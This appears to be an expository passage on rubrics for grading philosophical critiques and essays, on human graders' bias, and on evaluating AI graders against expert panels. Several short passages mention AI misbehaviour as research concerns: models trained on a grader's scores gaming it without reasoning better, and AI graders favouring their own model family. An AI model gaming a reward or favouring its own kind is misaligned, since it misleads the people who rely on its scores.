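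Even the validity ratings have another possible explanation. The argument against God is slightly harder to follow, because the reader has to see that if such a being were possible, the first line would imply that it exists in every possible world, including the one that is supposed to lack it. Some theists may have missed that step. Tobia replies that a difference between the arguments wouldn't explain why believers and non-believers rate them differently. That is a good reply for the strength ratings, but it is less convincing for validity, since only about 20 participants were not theists, and the gaps of 10 percentage points among agnostics and among atheists were too uncertain to show that theists differed from them.

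### How LMCA's raters score a critique

LMCA's rubric is a serious attempt to separate rigor from agreement with the grader's views when scoring philosophical objections. Cooper and colleagues have raters give each critique seven scores from zero to one.

| Score | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
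| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a patient reader can work out exactly what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to any argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, starting from centrality × strength |

Raters score centrality and strength from the point of view of someone who began by finding the position compelling. Suppose a position holds that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50% chance of being true, and that Z is true if either is. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. A critique that refuted X would cut this to 50%, a drop of one third, so its centrality is about 1/3. Raters can work this out whether they find Z obvious or absurd. Similarly, raters who have known an objection for years must score it as if meeting it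 for the first time.

Several other rules limit the influence of a rater's opinions. A critique that disagrees without giving a reason, for example by insisting that 10% is a lot when the position called it a little, gets a low score. If a position has two equally plausible readings, raters rely mainly on the one under which the critique does worse, so they can't help a critique they like by choosing a silly reading of its target. A mistaken example usually lowers the score for correctness but not for strength, so a rater annoyed by the mistake can record it without marking down an argument that succeeds anyway.

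### Multiplying two scores and ignoring authority

An example from LMCA shows why the team multiplies centrality by strength. One position is that approval voting is good partly because it spares voters from thinking strategically. A critique describes Alice, who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If Alice is sure that C will lose, she should approve only A, so she has to think strategically. Cooper gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength. Lukas Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. They seem to disagree about both, but the products are close, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both gave the critique 0.35 overall. The team therefore compares only the products. Dhoot and colleagues kept this feature when they used a condensed version of the rubric.

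Under the rubric, appeals to authority earn no strength, even though a remark such as "most philosophers think dualism is false" may be accurate and could be evidence. Bourget and Chalmers say in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that philosophers' opinions might be some guide to the truth if philosophy tends to converge on it, though they think it is unclear whether it does. But if such remarks earned strength, anyone attacking a minority view would gain marks just for pointing out that it was one. Part of the score would then measure agreement with the profession, and a dualist could not change that by arguing better.

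Cooper and colleagues offer one piece of direct evidence that the rubric separates rigor from agreement with the grader's views. In their test of 52 critiques, raters held opposite views about whether one critique's conclusion was correct, yet agreed closely about the critique's strength. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the raters had already discussed their scores when they reached that agreement. The team doesn't report the raters' views on the other positions, so readers can't check whether those views predicted the scores.

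### Two cases where the grader's views come back in

Two of the disagreements that remained after discussion show where the rubric stops working. One is about whether a person born without legs is as unfree to walk as a person whose legs the government removed. The other is about whether people's right to choose where they live defeats a plan to mix ethnic groups by relocating households. All four raters gave both critiques a centrality of 1 and thought both were clear, but they disagreed about strength.

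| Rater | Legs: strength | Legs: correctness | Legs: overall | Housing: strength | Housing: correctness | Housing: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Kastner | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Nguyen | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Oesterheld | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

Oesterheld gave the highest overall score in one case and the lowest in the other, so the gaps don't come from some raters being harsher in general.

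The critique about legs depends on an intuition. Under the rubric, raters score the correctness of such claims by combining their own sense of what is intuitive with a guess at what the average person would find intuitive. Suppose two raters both guess that the average person would find a comparison 60% convincing, but one finds it 20% convincing and the other 90%. If they weight both parts equally, their scores are 0.40 and 0.75, and the difference comes entirely from their own intuitions.

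The team could tell raters to ignore their own intuitions and score only what most people would find compelling, then check the raters' guesses with a survey. But the rubric would then reward popular intuitions even though it excludes popularity when scoring conclusions. It would also penalize arguments that depend on noticing something most people miss. Many philosophical arguments rest on an intuition, and there may be no neutral way to score one.

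The housing dispute was about whether the position's author had already allowed for the objection. Raters using the rubric are supposed to assume this only if it is clear. The position includes fair compensation for relocated households, which suggests that its author knew moving would burden them. But it doesn't mention a right to choose one's neighbors, so it is unclear whether the author overlooked that right or considered it and decided that equality mattered more.

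The text doesn't settle this, so each rater has to imagine the author. A rater who sympathizes with the plan might imagine a thoughtful egalitarian who has heard this objection many times, while one who finds it appalling might imagine someone who has never considered what being moved would be like. Cooper and colleagues don't say that politics caused this disagreement, and it may not have. But a rater's politics could easily affect the score here without the rubric revealing it.

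Scores in the middle of the overall scale depend on a similar judgment. A critique that deserves 0.5 should have no "extremely obvious response", and what seems obvious depends on which side of the debate the grader knows better. Including more background in the position would help with both problems, but not with the critique about legs.

### Scoring something opponents can agree on

Other rubrics are meant to avoid the problem by having graders judge something narrower. The simplest version has them judge only whether an argument is valid, not whether its premises are true. Tobia's results with theists suggest that graders' beliefs can still affect this judgment, but a proof checker could check validity instead once someone had formalized the argument. Most philosophy essays leave some premises unstated, though, so whoever formalizes an essay must decide what to add, and a sympathetic reader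 is more likely than a hostile one to find a premise that makes the argument valid.

RIET Lab's *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* describes a test of whether a model can reconstruct the standard arguments about consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, taken from encyclopedia articles. It doesn't score verdicts on moral dilemmas, because a verdict mixes a model's values with its reasoning. A grader who rejects consequentialism can still tell whether a model has stated the case for it accurately. But the test measures how well a model understands existing arguments, and a model could get a perfect score without producing a good new one.

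A team could also ask graders whether an informed opponent would need to reply to an argument. For example, Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about color but has never seen red. He argued that she learns something when she first sees it, so the physical facts are not all the facts. Physicalists think this argument fails, and many would give it a low mark for strength, but hardly any would deny that they have to answer it. Cooper and colleagues observe that both sides of a philosophical debate often recognize the same arguments as important even when the debate never ends.

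An answer to this question is a prediction, unlike a score for strength, so a team could check it by showing the argument to people who hold the opposing view. Nobody appears to have tried this in a grading study. Graders might predict badly. When Mahoney asked reviewers how well their ratings would agree with other people's, they expected a reliability of 0.69 for methodology, but the actual figure was 0.03. Some bad arguments also need a reply simply because many people believe them.

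### Measuring the bias

A team that can't remove the influence of graders' views can try to measure it, most simply by recording those views before grading starts. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, had 94 people say what they expected a study to find before reading a report of it. Those whose expectation came true rated the study's methods more highly. A team of philosophers could take its questions from the 100-question survey of 1,785 philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Comparing the panel's answers with the published results would show how far its views differed from the profession's. It would be better to ask the questions a few weeks before grading and include some irrelevant topics, so that graders don't start the first essay thinking about which side they are on.

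A correlation between graders' views and their scores doesn't by itself prove bias. Cooper and colleagues point out that people's intuitions and conclusions partly determine each other. A philosopher may have become a physicalist because arguments like the Mary thought experiment never seemed convincing, and that same reaction would explain a low score for an essay that relies on one.

Matched essays for opposite conclusions help separate an essay's quality from the grader's agreement with it, provided that people on both sides grade both essays. In Tobia's results, theists preferred the argument for God by 2.43 points and atheists preferred the opposing argument by 1.20. If both groups favor their own side by the same amount, that amount is (2.43 + 1.20) / 2, or about 1.8 points. The argument for God would then lead by 2.43 − 1.8, or about 0.6 points, among people with no stake in the question.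 Agnostics actually preferred it by 0.43. The two essays therefore don't have to be equally good for this method to work, which matters because few philosophical arguments have such a close mirror image.

Tobia's figures also show the value of a balanced panel. About 68% of the participants were theists and 16% atheists, so the group preferred the argument for God by about 1.5 points. With equal numbers of theists and atheists, the preference would have been about 0.6 points. If an AI system defended God's existence in 80% of its essays and doctoral students did so in 50% of theirs, the panel's imbalance would give the AI an unearned lead of about 0.3 points ([1.5 − 0.6] × 0.3). Randomly assigning the conclusion each essay defends would remove this lead whatever the panel believed.

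Balancing a panel is hard because expertise and belief often go together. Tobia notes that Bourget and Chalmers had earlier found a stronger link between philosophy of religion and theism than between any other specialty and view. A team that wanted as many atheists as theists might have to recruit people who know less about the subject. Balance also cancels out bias only if the two sides are equally biased, and Koehler's skeptics may have been a little more biased than his parapsychologists.

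### Ranking instead of scoring

Graders can also compare texts in pairs and say only which is better. LMCA's ranking measure compares only critiques of the same position, so if a rater who likes a position scores every critique of it 0.2 too low, the ranking doesn't change. Ranking also avoids arguments about whether a decent critique deserves 0.5 or 0.6.

Comparing two essays doesn't always cancel out a rater's sympathies. One critique of a housing plan might defend individual liberty, while another objects that the plan does too little for the poor. A libertarian and a socialist could rank them in opposite orders. Ranking is even less suitable for two essays with opposite conclusions, since choosing the better essay feels like choosing a side. If a team uses pairs, both essays should defend the same conclusion, preferably on similar grounds.

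Ranking also can't show whether the better of two essays is any good, so it can't establish whether AI philosophy has reached a professional standard. It also requires several texts on each topic. In the original version of LMCA, 163 of the 442 positions had only one critique and so contributed nothing to the rankings.

### Does agreement come at the cost of depth?

A critic might say that all these rubrics produce agreement by leaving out whatever makes philosophy worth reading. Graders can agree more easily about whether an essay has a thesis and answers an objection than about whether it is deep, so a team that wants high inter-rater reliability has a reason to leave depth out of its rubric.

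*Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), a study of students' argumentative essays, had two teachers score each essay as weak, fair or good on five traits. The teachers agreed no better than chance on two of them, the use of evidence and dialectical reasonableness, which roughly means how well an essay helps resolve a disagreement. The researchers left both out of their analysis and kept logical cogency, rhetorical effectiveness and rebuttal, for which weighted kappas ranged from 0.22 to 0.55. This was sensible, because scores on which graders agree only by chance can't show whether students improved. But a philosopher would probably care more about dialectical reasonableness than rhetoric.

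LMCA's rubric also gives little credit for originality. Insight and good writing together might raise a middling critique's score from 0.5 to 0.6. Raters score familiar objections as if they were new, so a textbook objection can do as well as an original one. An objection that opened a new debate without winning it would score poorly for strength.

This is defensible for critiques. Somebody who wants to know whether a position is sound needs the objection that refutes it, even if that objection is 300 years old. Centrality also captures part of what people mean by depth, because a deep objection usually attacks something the whole position relies on. The criticism is much more serious for essays, which readers often value for a new idea that the author hasn't fully defended.

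A team that grades essays can score rigor and depth separately, as Meng and colleagues' rubric does, so it doesn't have to drop depth to get reliable scores for rigor. If graders agreed closely about rigor but poorly about depth, the team could report each score with its reliability and use more graders for depth. Even if a single grader's reliability were only 0.1, the average of 20 graders' scores would have a reliability of about 0.7. More graders wouldn't help if the reliability were really zero, but two teachers are too few to show that it is.

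A score for depth needs careful wording because it can favor some conclusions over others. In Meng and colleagues' rubric, an essay gets the lowest mark for depth if it relies on "unexamined, commonsense views" and can earn the highest by powerfully challenging the foundations of the question. An essay that examines common sense at length and concludes that it is right isn't shallow, but a hurried grader might notice only the conclusion and mark it down, which wouldn't happen to an essay arguing that tables don't exist.

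Originality may be easier to grade if a team asks separately whether anyone has made the argument before and whether it is worth having. A specialist can often settle the first question by searching the literature, whatever they think of the conclusion. Graders' own views are likely to matter most on the second.

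## Can AI graders do better than the expert panel?

Experts need a lot of time to apply even a good rubric, while an AI grader can score thousands of texts in an afternoon. In August 2026, the best models still agreed with LMCA's experts less closely than the experts agreed with one another. Models may soon close that gap, but comparing a model's scores with a panel's can hardly show that the model judges better than the panel, because the comparison counts every difference as the model's mistake.

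### Checking a grader against experts

*LLM judges on trial*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that researchers turned to AI graders because human grading was too slow and expensive for the growing number of tests. It also lists some known biases of AI graders, which tend to favor texts by models from their own family and can prefer longer texts or ones in a particular style.

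AI graders don't get tired, but they can score the same text differently from run to run, so teams often run them several times and average the scores. Long reasoning also adds to the cost. When Dhoot and colleagues limited Qwen3.8-27B to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per critique, the model usually hit the limit before it finished reasoning. They raised the limit to 4,096 but then tested the model on 324 critiques instead of 747.

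A grader's scores on LMCA can be compared with the experts' in several ways, and the choice affects how good the grader looks. Cooper and colleagues note in their original paper that only a few leading models had a smaller average squared error than a grader that gave every critique the dataset's average score, just over 0.3. Such a grader can't tell a good critique from a bad one, and it does well only because squared error heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

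A ranking measure avoids this problem. On the one used in LMCA, where lower is better, GPT-5 scored 0.080, the older GPT-4o 0.146, and random guessing 0.173. Newer and larger models generally ranked critiques better, although Cooper and colleagues had worried that training models to please users might make them worse critics. Extra "thinking" before answering made little difference. The team's best guess was that companies had trained this thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that it didn't carry over to philosophy.

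### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA with two other tests to form the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

| Part | Weight | What it tests | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Whether a model scores critiques as experts do | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Whether a model can answer questions in decision theory | about 100 |

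ACCoRD asks a model related questions separately and compares the answers. For example, a model shouldn't give a higher probability to A and B both being true than to A alone. The index uses 567 such checks that the researchers approved by hand. A model can pass them all and still be wrong, since false beliefs can be consistent. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions, many about what to do when someone can predict your behavior or when you're dealing with a near copy of yourself.

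The weighted average of the three ceilings is 91. As of August 10, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Anthropic collaborated on the index, so an outside team's results would be useful. Epoch AI also publishes LMCA scores, but it takes them from the index's own leaderboard.

Perfect scores on the other two parts would contribute 40 points, so Opus 5 must have scored at least about 56 on LMCA. There seem to be no results for models released since August, the best of which would probably score higher. Scores on the index had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027, meaning that the best models will score too close to the maximum to be told apart. DTBench is already nearly saturated, since Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly.

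### Training a grader on expert scores

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how the LMCA project trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on its experts' scores. The experts had recorded few reasons for their scores, so the model had little expert reasoning to imitate. The researchers therefore had Qwen answer immediately with a single digit from 0 to 9. They calculated its rating by averaging the possible digits, weighted by the probability Qwen gave each one. This method takes one step and gives the same result every time.

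The untrained Qwen was only slightly less accurate when it answered immediately, with a ranking error of 0.108 compared with 0.100 when it reasoned first. Skipping the reasoning made a larger difference for the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, whose error rose from 0.050 to 0.065.

During training, the researchers rewarded Qwen most for the digit closest to the expert's score and less for nearby digits. If they had rewarded it only for getting the average right, it could have learned to rate a middling critique by putting half its probability on 1 and half on 8.

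The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways. Qwen improved on the test critiques every time, closing about half of its original gap with Opus 4.8. Longer training helped more. In one split, Qwen's error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training critiques, and to 0.053 after twelve. The training used only 262 critiques, which one expert could score in about a working week at ten minutes each.

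Most of the improvement came from recognizing weak critiques, many of them AI-written, and it persisted when the researchers rewrote the critiques. But a grader that has learned to reject bad critiques may still be poor at telling good ones from excellent ones, which is necessary for comparing skilled philosophers with strong AI systems.

The researchers suggest using trained graders to train models that write critiques. They expect those models to find ways to get high scores without reasoning better. A grader that is accurate on ordinary critiques could therefore be much less accurate on critiques by a model trained on its scores.

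### Scoring objections that no expert has read

Researchers may also want to score new AI objections without asking an expert to read each one. Cooper and colleagues do this by showing an AI grader the rubric and three scored critiques of the same position. The index doesn't yet include the AI grader's scores, but the team hopes to add them.

The argument about Aunt Dahlia, whose beliefs are all supposed to be true, shows how the examples could help. Experts scored the critique of its first premise near 0, but they gave 0.95 or more to one that said calling all her beliefs true is itself a moral claim. Suppose a new critique objects that nobody is right about everything. A grader without examples might score it highly because it seems sensible. The examples make it clearer that the dispute is about whether the premises are purely factual, so it doesn't matter whether Aunt Dahlia is infallible.

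The same examples could lead a grader to undervalue a good objection of a new kind, if the grader gives high scores to whatever resembles the best example. The method may also work less well on objections by a much stronger model, so an expert would still need to score a sample from each new model.

### When AI graders agree with one another

If experts are scarce, a team might check one AI grader against another. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can go wrong. In the study, 105 people who had written AI papers compared pairs of unlabelled literature reviews, which summarize the research on a topic. The reviews covered AI topics, and some were written by people and others by AI systems. The experts said which review in each pair was better in five respects. The researchers then had Qwen3-235B judge 500 of the comparisons and measured how often it agreed with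 a second AI grader, DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Quality | AI grader agrees with experts | Experts agree with each other | AI graders agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Support for claims | 55% | 56% | 75% |
| Structure | 60% | 64% | 75% |
| Research suggestions | 62% | 56% | 74% |
| Overall usefulness | 61% | 86% | 75% |

The experts agreed so little about support for claims and research suggestions that it is hard to say whether the AI grader was wrong on these. The evidence that it was wrong is much stronger for overall usefulness, where the experts mostly agreed with one another and the grader often disagreed with them. Part of the gap between the grader and the experts may come from the scoring, because the grader got half a point whatever it chose when the experts had no preference, which pulls its figures towards 50%.

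In the published rankings for overall usefulness, the experts put the human reviews first, ahead of nine AI systems, while the AI grader put them eighth. Yet the grader ranked the AI systems almost exactly as the experts did, with only two pairs of neighbors swapped. Both swaps moved a Qwen system up, as one might expect from a Qwen grader biased toward its own family. A grader like this could be useful for choosing between AI systems and still be badly wrong about whether any of them writes as well as a person.

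Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI graders share a bias toward fluent, polished text. Suppose that a quarter of the variation in each AI grader's scores comes from true quality, half from a bias that all the graders share, and a quarter from chance. Two graders' scores would then correlate at 0.75, but each grader's scores would correlate with true quality at only 0.50. Averaging the scores of a hundred such graders would raise this to 0.58, because averaging removes nearly all of the chance variation but none of the shared bias.

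When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen past comparisons that resembled the new one, along with research suggestions taken from human reviews, the correlation between its ranking of the systems and the experts' ranking rose from 0.47 to 0.79. However, the original grader's biggest mistake was ranking the human reviews too low. Examples drawn from human writing could fix that by teaching it to favor text that looks human, even if it became no better at judging research.

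A team can also measure an AI grader's bias and correct for it. UK AISI recommends a statistical model that splits each score into contributions from different factors, such as whether the grader was a person or an AI. Suppose an AI grader scores 1,000 essays by people and 1,000 by AI, and gives the AI essays 0.8 marks more on average. Experts then score 50 essays from each group and give the AI essays only 0.1 marks more, while the AI grader's gap on the same essays is 0.7. The grader seems to favor AI essays by 0.6 marks, so the corrected lead is 0.2.

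This correction depends on the 100 essays that experts read. If the difference between the grader's score and the experts' typically varies by about one mark from essay to essay, the correction has a margin of error of about 0.4 marks, so the team couldn't say which group was better, even with 2,000 essays.

### What a score near the ceiling means

A perfect judge would score an estimated 85 on LMCA. We can use this ceiling to roughly estimate how other experts would score if they were as reliable as LMCA's experts and made unrelated errors. The calculation treats each existing score as one expert's, because most critiques in LMCA were scored by only one expert.

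| Grader | Expected LMCA score |
|---|---|
| One new expert | 72 |
| Average of four new experts | 81 |
| Average of twelve new experts | 84 |
| Perfect judge of true scores | 85 |

A model that scored 78 would therefore match LMCA's scores better than another expert would. This could happen even if the model had learned everything from experts, because their careless mistakes go in different directions. A model trained on hundreds of scores can learn the general pattern without copying each mistake. Beating a panel of four is much harder to demonstrate, because that panel is only four points short of a perfect score and the ceiling is uncertain.

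An AI grader can also score high by copying the experts' habits. Suppose 72% of the variation in LMCA's scores comes from true quality, 14% from the main rater's habits, such as a liking for short critiques, and 14% from chance. A model that judged true quality perfectly and ignored the habits would score 85, as would one that had learned all the habits but missed about a fifth of the variation in true quality.

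Models could take other shortcuts too, since a critique's style in LMCA is often a clue to its score. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well using such clues alone.

### Recognizing a better judge

Scores from new experts could distinguish model A from model B. If a new expert were as noisy as the main rater but had different habits, model A's scores would still correlate with the expert's at 0.85, while model B's would correlate at 0.68. Fifty critiques of different positions would usually be enough to show this difference, and the expert could score them in about a day. The expert should come from outside the LMCA team's circle, because a close colleague may have the same habits.

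But new experts can't identify a model that detects what nearly all experts miss. Suppose a critique says that a position's three requirements for a fair voting system contradict one another. The panel gives the critique 0.8. A model gives it 0.1 and describes a voting system that meets all three requirements. A new panel that didn't see the model's reply would probably also score the critique at about 0.8, so the model would be counted as wrong again.

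In this case anyone can check the model's voting system and see that the critique fails. A team could collect the critiques on which a model and the panel differ most and ask new experts to look for a demonstrable mistake behind either score, without telling them which score is the model's. The mistake might be an invalid step, a false statement or a misreading of the position. If the experts looked at 40 disagreements and found 15 mistakes by the panel and 5 by the model, that would be good evidence that the model was more careful on those critiques. The test would reveal little about the other 20, which might depend on intuitions, like the critique about being born without legs. It would also miss mistakes that the model and the panel both made.

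For the remaining cases, a team could test whether experts change their scores after reading the model's reasons. The limited evidence so far is discouraging. Cooper, LMCA's main rater, found AI ratings of little help when she rechecked her own. But that was one person's impression of 2025 models, and a stronger model might point out more of what she had missed.

Cooper also rechecked scores elsewhere in LMCA where she disagreed most with the best AI graders. This probably corrected some mistakes, but it could also make AI graders look better than they are, because she was less likely to catch mistakes that the models had also made.

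A fair experiment would separate the effect of the model's reasons for its score from the effect of a second look. Some experts would reread the critique with no help, and others would reread it with the model's reasons. A third group would read the model's best case for a randomly chosen score. If the third group's scores moved towards the random score as much as the second group's moved towards the model's real one, the experiment would show that the model was persuasive, but not that it was a better judge.
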